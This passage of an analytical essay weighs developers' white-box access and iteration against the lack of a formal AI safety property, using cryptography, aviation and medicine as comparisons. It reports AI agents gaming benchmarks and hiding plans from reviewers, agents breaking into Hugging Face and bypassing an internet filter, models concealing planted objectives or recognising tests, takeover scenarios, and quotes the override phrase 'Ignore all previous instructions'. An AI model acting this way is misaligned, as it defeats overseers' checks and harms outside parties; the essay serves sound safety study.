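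Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Gradient descent changes a model's behaviour more effectively than rewards and punishments from outside, even if the person running it has no idea how the model works. Belrose went further and said that interpretability had a poor record in alignment compared with training on human ratings.

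Byrnes was tired of the argument, so he asked everyone to stop saying "white box" and "black box" and offered two statements he hoped both sides would accept. The first was that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. The designers of an aircraft or operating system can usually explain its odd behaviour much sooner, often within minutes for software. The second was that a developer can read and change every number in the model, which no one can do with even a mouse's brain. He thought neither statement alone was enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

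Whether white-box access or iteration matters more depends on the fault. If a test reveals that an assistant flatters its users, the developer can train it to flatter them less without knowing which weights were responsible. If the assistant behaves well in every test but would behave badly in some situation nobody has tried, there is no error for training to reduce, and the developer has to find the fault some other way, perhaps by examining the model's internals.

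Byrnes's larger objection was that the essay assumes future AI will resemble today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while they answer questions. People's brains change as they think, even when they work out a problem lying in bed. If a future AI learns this way, a developer's test results from Monday may no longer hold on Tuesday because the system has changed. People can also keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, so some kinds of learning leave unused plans in place.

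In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models. She said it holds as long as developers use some kind of white-box optimisation, which means adjusting the system's internals directly. Her reply addresses the point about secret desires better than the point about testing. Developers could still save a copy of a system that keeps learning and rerun the copy as often as needed, but the results would describe the saved copy while the system in use kept changing. They would have to test the system repeatedly during use or stop it from learning.

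### A search for a hidden objective

Sam Marks, who accepted many of the developer's advantages in a comment on Byrnes's post, later helped lead an experiment at Anthropic that tested the value of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a secret aim and asked teams of researchers to discover it.

Many developers use a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on fictional documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors, and it began to exploit the other five as well. It had apparently picked up a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to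 reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read answers, and it failed. Some of the successful researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of simpler patterns. A researcher can often guess what a pattern represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Others searched the training data or tried unusual prompts, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to hide the objective only when it spoke as the assistant.

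This is good evidence that auditors benefit from access, but only one team lacked it. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, the team without access would have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, and relied heavily on the data. The fictional documents described the errors explicitly, so a team could read about the errors by searching for the right words. If a harmful aim arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

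### Ten failures corrected

Correcting a known fault is easier than finding a hidden one, and developers have begun to automate it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced several faults in language models, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open-weight models, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and invented facts.

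Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw its scores on between three and five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It then tried again, and could read what the others had learned. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

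closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards, the method closed 0.3 of a 0.4 gap, or 75%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by neglecting one of them. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

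The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each fault completely hidden from them. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the fault when another AI model invented new ways to provoke it in conversation.

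The size of the improvement varied. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. On sycophancy, in the runs Chen and colleagues used to compare setups, the agents closed less than 30%.

The comparison with people is also less fair than these figures suggest. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky measurements. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of about three points, the highest-scoring one would appear about eight points better than it was. The study does show the value of repetition, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and can try a method, see it fail and try another before a person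 finishes the first experiment.

The work on jailbreaks also used an interpretability result. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) had identified a pattern in the activations of many chat models that largely controls whether they refuse. Adding the pattern makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Chen and colleagues' agents edited this pattern in a small model and combined the edit with ordinary safety training, but the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The discovery also helps attackers who have a model's weights.

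Correcting one behaviour can damage another. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability, but their check could not detect a loss smaller than about 11 points. Scores on one test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks and deception.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Belrose hoped for this sort of progress in 2023, when she wrote that developers could use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. She warned that this would fail if capabilities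 jumped too quickly, and one commenter on Byrnes's post wanted a better reason to trust the approach than a feeling that repeated design ought to work. The experiment provides some evidence, but the two models were about equally capable.

### Corrections and their tests

When the agents in Chen and colleagues' study optimised for a single benchmark, the model learned to do well on it but kept the underlying fault, so the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Using several different benchmarks made this failure less likely, but someone had to know about the fault and write the benchmarks first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no benchmark to optimise for when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have measured. Some faults may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each correction would take days to test.

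The agents sometimes tried to improve the score rather than the model. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier result. In others, it created training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewing program. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might interfere with the scoring itself.

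A cryptographer who repairs ECB by switching to CBC can prove what the repair achieves against every adversary in the security game, while a developer who retrains an AI model can only test it again. If the test missed a flaw the first time, retraining and repeating the same test will not reveal it, and the rising scores may make the developer more confident.

### A withheld release and an escaped test

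In September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October, did not reliably stay within its permissions. The company shelved the release before the problem could affect the public, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI could make that decision without a theorem about the model or a complete definition of harm.

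Two months earlier, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could break into computer systems, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them.

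The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Access to the agents' messages helped investigators work out what had happened, but it did not stop the attack. With 1,200 agents running at once, a complete record can help stop an attack only if a person or a reliable program reads it in time.

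OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its controls. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other work with its most capable models. The second incident appears to have been much less damaging than the first, but the strengthened controls had not been enough to prevent it.

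A cryptographer can attack a cipher on a laptop without endangering anyone, and a broken cipher can't act on its own. A developer testing a capable agent needs working safeguards before the test has shown whether they are necessary. Repeated trials are therefore much safer with a chatbot that invents references than with an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

### Models that recognise tests

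For a given key and input, AES gives the same output whether or not someone is testing it. A language model, however, can respond to signs of a test, such as an implausible story or a company that doesn't exist. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and used the full pollution controls only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could acquire similar behaviour through training if it often received high scores for behaving well in situations that looked like tests.

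Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. The developer will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, ten times too low. Running more tests of the same kind will reduce the random error in this figure but won't correct this bias.

Models have become better at recognising their situation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that signs of this had "jumped" in the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, but the developer can no longer assume that good behaviour in the test will continue in use.

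White-box access helps developers investigate whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes how researchers looked for activation patterns that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake. When they suppressed these patterns and reran some of the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. No one could do this to a person suspected of behaving well only for an inspector. But the researchers could suppress only the patterns they had found, and changing a model's activations may also affect its behaviour in unrelated ways.

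Chen and colleagues faced the same problem when their agents trained larger models against simulated conversations. An agent could have raised the score by making the model better at spotting the simulation, so the researchers rejected any method that increased signs that the model recognised the test. This rule still allows methods that teach the model to recognise tests without showing it.

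## Does the missing safety property outweigh the developer's advantages?

A model that recognises tests can score better after every round of training without becoming any safer in use. This is an extreme case of a general worry about white-box access and iteration. Written out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Access to a model and repeated trials make it safer only if the developer has some criterion for judging whether a change helped.
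2. Without a formal safety property, that criterion is a proxy, such as a refusal rate or a grader's score.
3. A model can satisfy the proxy and still fail in situations nobody tested.
4. Nobody can correct some of these failures afterwards.

The conclusion is that the missing property outweighs the developer's advantages. The first premise is nearly true by definition. A gradient, for example, is always the gradient of some measure of error, and without such a measure there is no direction to move the weights. The other premises are easier to dispute. The step from the premises to the conclusion is also easier to dispute, because a failure that nobody can correct may be extremely unlikely.

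### Safer aircraft and safer drugs

Flying has become much safer even though nobody has a formula that is true of an aircraft exactly when it is safe to fly. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, reports that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Arnold Barnett, who led the research, suggests that the improvement came from extensive training, the work of regulators and accident investigators, and technology such as collision-avoidance systems.

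The second premise doesn't account for how aviation did this. A crash is itself the harm rather than a proxy for it, and investigators can recognise one without a definition. They can then find the cause, and airlines can change their aircraft or procedures.

However, people had to die before anyone could learn from a crash. The industry could also carry on after each crash, and it took about ten years to halve the risk. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months has much less time to learn from each model's accidents, and the next model may fail in different ways.

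Doctors try to identify risks before harm occurs, which often means relying on a proxy. In the 1980s they gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. In 1989 a large American trial showed that two of these drugs suppressed the beats but that patients who took them died more often than patients on a placebo. The proxy had misled doctors for years, and they discovered this by counting deaths, which required no formal definition of health.

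An AI developer can check a proxy in the same way when the harm is visible. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains, and the developer can ask why the tests missed it. But a user who gets useful advice from a chatbot on poisoning a relative will not report it. The second premise is therefore too strong for visible harms that people can survive, and about right for other harms.

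Security engineers also work without airtight guarantees. They try to make attacks slower and more expensive, and they improve their defences gradually. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, draw a less comfortable lesson from the same field. The programming languages C and C++ let a faulty program write outside its allotted memory, which attackers can exploit to take over a computer. For decades, engineers have invented defences and attackers have found ways around them. Languages such as Rust and Python prevent nearly all such errors by design.

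The engineers who designed those languages needed only one exact rule, that a program may not access memory outside its limits, and a way to enforce it. They could do this without a complete definition of secure software. A developer without a full safety property may still be able to find narrow ones, such as the information-flow rules for agents.

### What a million clean tests show

The third premise says that a model can pass its tests and fail elsewhere. How much a clean record rules out is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a developer tests a model on *n* independent inputs, drawn at random from the same mixture that users will send, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

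(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a post-approval study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of the 1,250 patients had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

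A million clean tests of an AI model put an upper bound of about 3 in a million on its failure rate. If people use the model a billion times a day, the tests can't rule out 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

To reach the cryptographers' 2⁻¹²⁸, the developer would need 3 × 2¹²⁸ tests, or about 10³⁹. At a billion tests a second, running them would take more than two trillion times the age of the universe.

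These figures assume that the developer notices every failure. When researchers report that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a judge model catches only half of a chatbot's harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6 in a million.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the million prompts are really 1,000 requests, each reworded 1,000 times. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the developer has run only 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

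Iteration doesn't get around this arithmetic, because retraining a model to fix a failure produces a new model, and the old model's clean tests no longer count in full. Butler and Finelli of NASA examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years.

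They also asked whether repeated testing and repair would be quicker. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.08% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

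The figure 2⁻¹²⁸ is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try, and cryptographers don't obtain it by testing. It describes a cipher's real security only if the cipher has no hidden weakness, and nobody is anywhere near that certain that any cipher has none. If an expert thought there was a 1% chance that somebody would find a practical attack on a scheme within ten years, the user's risk over that time would be about 1%, whatever the key length. HAWK's designers also had impressive security exponents. The cryptographer's advantage over the AI engineer is therefore much smaller than the gap between 2⁻¹²⁸ and 3 in a million, although for AES it is still large.

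### Failures that give warning

A developer who only counts bad answers ignores useful information. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time in a small test but still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these chances and used them to predict failures that had not yet happened.

They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. If one writes the probability as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance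 (10⁻³). The exponent has halved, so the worst query in 10,000 should get one about 3% of the time (10⁻¹·⁵), and the worst in 100,000 about 18% (10⁻⁰·⁷⁵). A developer could predict this after testing only a thousand queries, even if the model had refused every one.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, they underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method underestimated it in 72%.

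This is a good answer to the third premise for failures that become gradually more likely. It also uses white-box access, since in most of the experiments the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling thousands of answers. However, they measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is a proxy for useful instructions. A factor of ten also matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to expect 300 failures a day or 3,000.

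The method also has to extrapolate further in practice than it did in the experiments. Jones and colleagues predicted risks for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer who tests a million queries and then serves a billion a day will pass that limit on the second day.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success. It used 30% of 7,725 queries, made up of 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, to predict the risk from the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But if the researchers split the wordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both groups. The result then shows that one can predict how a model will respond to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting its responses to new requests.

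Neither method would detect a failure with a sudden trigger. The sleeper agents, for example, might have shown no increase in risk until somebody tried a prompt dated 2024. The third premise therefore holds, but for fewer failures than it first seems to cover.

### Chosen inputs and changed behaviour

All these calculations assume that the inputs in use come from the same mixture as the test inputs. An attacker can break this assumption with a single prompt. Suppose one prompt in ten billion is a working jailbreak. A million random tests will almost certainly miss it, and the bound of 3 in a million will be correct for ordinary users. But if somebody finds the jailbreak and posts it online, and 10,000 people copy it the next day, the model fails 10,000 times.

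The bound can be extended to some changes in the inputs. If no input is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests. If a harmful request becomes a thousand times as common after a news story, a bound of 3 in a million could rise to 3 in 1,000. But an attacker who always sends the same long prompt might make it 10⁵⁰ times as common, which would raise the bound far above 1, where it no longer limits the failure rate.

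Jones and colleagues likewise assumed attackers who don't adapt, so their forecasts would not cover somebody who studied each refusal and reworded the request.

The bound also doesn't hold if the model behaves differently under test. Williams-King and colleagues describe a crude version of this in ordinary software. Much of the ransomware written by Russian groups does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. An analyst with such a keyboard could run the program a million times and see no harm. The rule of three would then correctly bound the failure rate on that computer, but the bound wouldn't apply to a computer with an English keyboard.

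The analyst can find the keyboard check by reading the program. A developer who suspects that a language model recognises tests has to search its activations for the equivalent, with tools that find only some of what is there. More tests can't replace this search, because if the model recognises them, the developer learns nothing about its behaviour in use.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky has made the best-known case for the fourth premise. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He accepts that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. But they can't train the dangerous system by letting it fail and correcting it, so those lessons have to carry over to it. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years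 and unlimited retries.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses space probes to illustrate the difficulty. In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates the engineers had planned to use to fix mistakes.

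AI developers can retrain a faulty model only while they control its weights, its training data and the records of what it does. An agent capable enough to interfere with these could make a correctable fault permanent.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it would have entered orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but it could not fully reproduce the flight in tests on the ground. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe, and that the step from a safe AI to a dangerous one is larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space.

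In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try but thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant nobody could learn anything beforehand. The 2026 essay explicitly rejects that reading. The remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones.

Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), questions how much follows from calling something a "critical try". Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as NASA did when it landed astronauts on the Moon after practising in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. The argument therefore also needs the premise that failure is reasonably likely even after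 people have learned everything they can in safer conditions.

Carlsmith also thinks some critical tries may be avoidable. If the rest of the world stays strong enough, no single AI system will be able to take over, and people can catch and study one that tries. This becomes harder if people rely on other AI systems to restrain it, because those systems might join in. Several systems might also try to seize power at around the same time without any agreement, perhaps during a war or after seeing one of them begin. People would have a better chance to notice and respond if the attempts were months apart.

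Early warnings have come sooner than Yudkowsky expected in at least one respect. *AGI Ruin* predicts that AI systems will start deliberately looking more aligned to deceive their developers when they reach superintelligence. Williams-King and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model far short of that level, already showed intentional deception. Researchers could therefore study at least a mild form of the problem in systems too weak to take over. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was another warning, and OpenAI had time to respond to it.

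Yudkowsky would reply that weak systems can still mislead people about strong ones. You can't tell whether somebody will be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because they may well decide that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. A commenter on his essay answered that the two sides disagree about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that the essay gives no way to measure it. I agree. Banks learn something about employees by trusting them with small sums first, but they also use audits and limits because a good record isn't proof. Yudkowsky's examples show that lessons from safe conditions can fail to carry over, but not how often they will.

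Yudkowsky thinks the field is missing a good enough understanding of how AI systems think, rather than a formal safety property. He says that no mathematical guarantee could have covered the Mars Observer, because it was tested under different conditions from those of its flight, and that MIRI always knew mathematics couldn't prove an AI safe. A formal property would be subject to the same critical try, because the people who wrote it would have to describe the world correctly before the dangerous system ran.

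Good designers can be wrong about how their design will behave. In 1954 the designers of an American thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 6 megatons. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the bomb produced 15, and that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers' calculations were exact, but they rested on the false assumption that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

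### Definitions, access and results

The table compares what happened in four cases where a field had an exact definition or white-box access, and also includes aviation.

| Case | Exact definition | White-box access | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Yes | Anyone can study the design, but the key is secret | No known practical attack on the full cipher |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Developers can change the training method | A provable limit on what one record reveals, with some loss of accuracy |
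| Image robustness | Yes, for small changes | Developers and usually attackers | The best classifier in 2024 was right on about 74% of altered pictures |
| Language-model safeguards | Not for harmful content | Developers, and anyone if the weights are public | Fewer ordinary failures, but jailbreaks continue |
| Commercial aviation | No complete one | Manufacturers and accident investigators | Deaths per boarding fell 39-fold in about 50 years |

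Researchers working on image robustness had both an exact definition and full access, yet they made little progress in ten years, so an exact definition is not enough. Aviation shows that a complete definition isn't always necessary. Five cases can refute a general rule, but they are too few and too different to show how much a definition usually helps.

Williams-King and colleagues mention one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from image classifiers. Carlini has suggested that researchers made that problem too difficult by also giving the attacker white-box access. Developers who keep their weights secret have an advantage that the designers of image classifiers lacked. But Carlini also thinks securing language models may be harder still.

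The cases with provable or lasting success also didn't depend on a model learning the right thing. The designers of AES could choose any operations that scrambled the message thoroughly and that someone with the key could reverse. The proof of differential privacy follows from the steps of the training method, whatever the model learns. But a robust image classifier has to match people's judgments of what a cat looks like. Nobody can write those judgments down, so developers have to rely on training, and the definition of robustness doesn't specify how to train a classifier to match them.

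Even if someone wrote down a formal safety property for a chatbot, its developer could be in the same position as the designers of image classifiers. If φ, the test for an acceptable answer, were too slow or too abstract to use as a filter, the developer would know precisely what the model should do but might still be unable to train one that does it.

### Verdicts for different failures

Whether the missing property outweighs the developer's advantages depends on the kind of failure.

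The missing safety property doesn't outweigh the developer's advantages when errors are accidental. An assistant that invents a medical reference once in 10,000 answers will do so about 100 times in a million tests, enough to measure the rate fairly well and to see whether retraining has halved it. Users will report some of the errors the tests missed, and the developer can correct the model again. This works only if each error is tolerable and somebody notices it. If a single error could kill someone, as in a system that controls an aircraft or sets drug doses, Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies and testing alone is too weak.

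For deliberate misuse, the answer depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Attackers have the easier task. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the instruction "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the standing instructions of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. A developer can still make attacks rarer and harder, which is enough if a jailbreak produces an insult or a pirated poem. But if one success gives somebody a working method for making a biological weapon, the missing property outweighs iteration, because the developer can't take that knowledge back. The missing property matters less for agents, since exact rules can block a forbidden payment even if an attacker completely controls the model.

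If a model conceals its behaviour, iteration loses most of its value because developers can no longer trust rising scores. They still have white-box access, and the audits that found a hidden objective suggest this can be a real advantage, although researchers had planted that objective. Until auditors regularly find concealed aims that arose by accident, I think the missing property outweighs the developer's advantages here too. Better tools for reading a model's internals could change that, even without a formal definition of safety.

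Irreversible harm is the hardest case for the developer, because fixing the system afterward can't undo the harm, and any iteration beforehand has to rely on systems that can't yet cause it. A developer can still reduce the risk by limiting what a system can do, watching for early signs of harm, or deciding not to run it. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line program that NASA's most careful programmers, through extreme effort, kept to about four bugs, where ordinary professional code of that length would have between 6,000 and 20,000. The program cost about $30 million a year, and NASA has still lost missions to software faults. Its programmers also had a specification to check the code against, which the developer of a general-purpose AI system doesn't have.

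When irreversible harm is a realistic possibility, the missing safety property outweighs the developer's advantages of access and iteration. But even a proof of that property would not guarantee safety, because the proof could contain an error. When cryptographers eventually noticed the error in OCB2's security proof, they could still repair the scheme. A similar error in a safety proof for a system that could do irreversible harm might be discovered only when the harm occurred.
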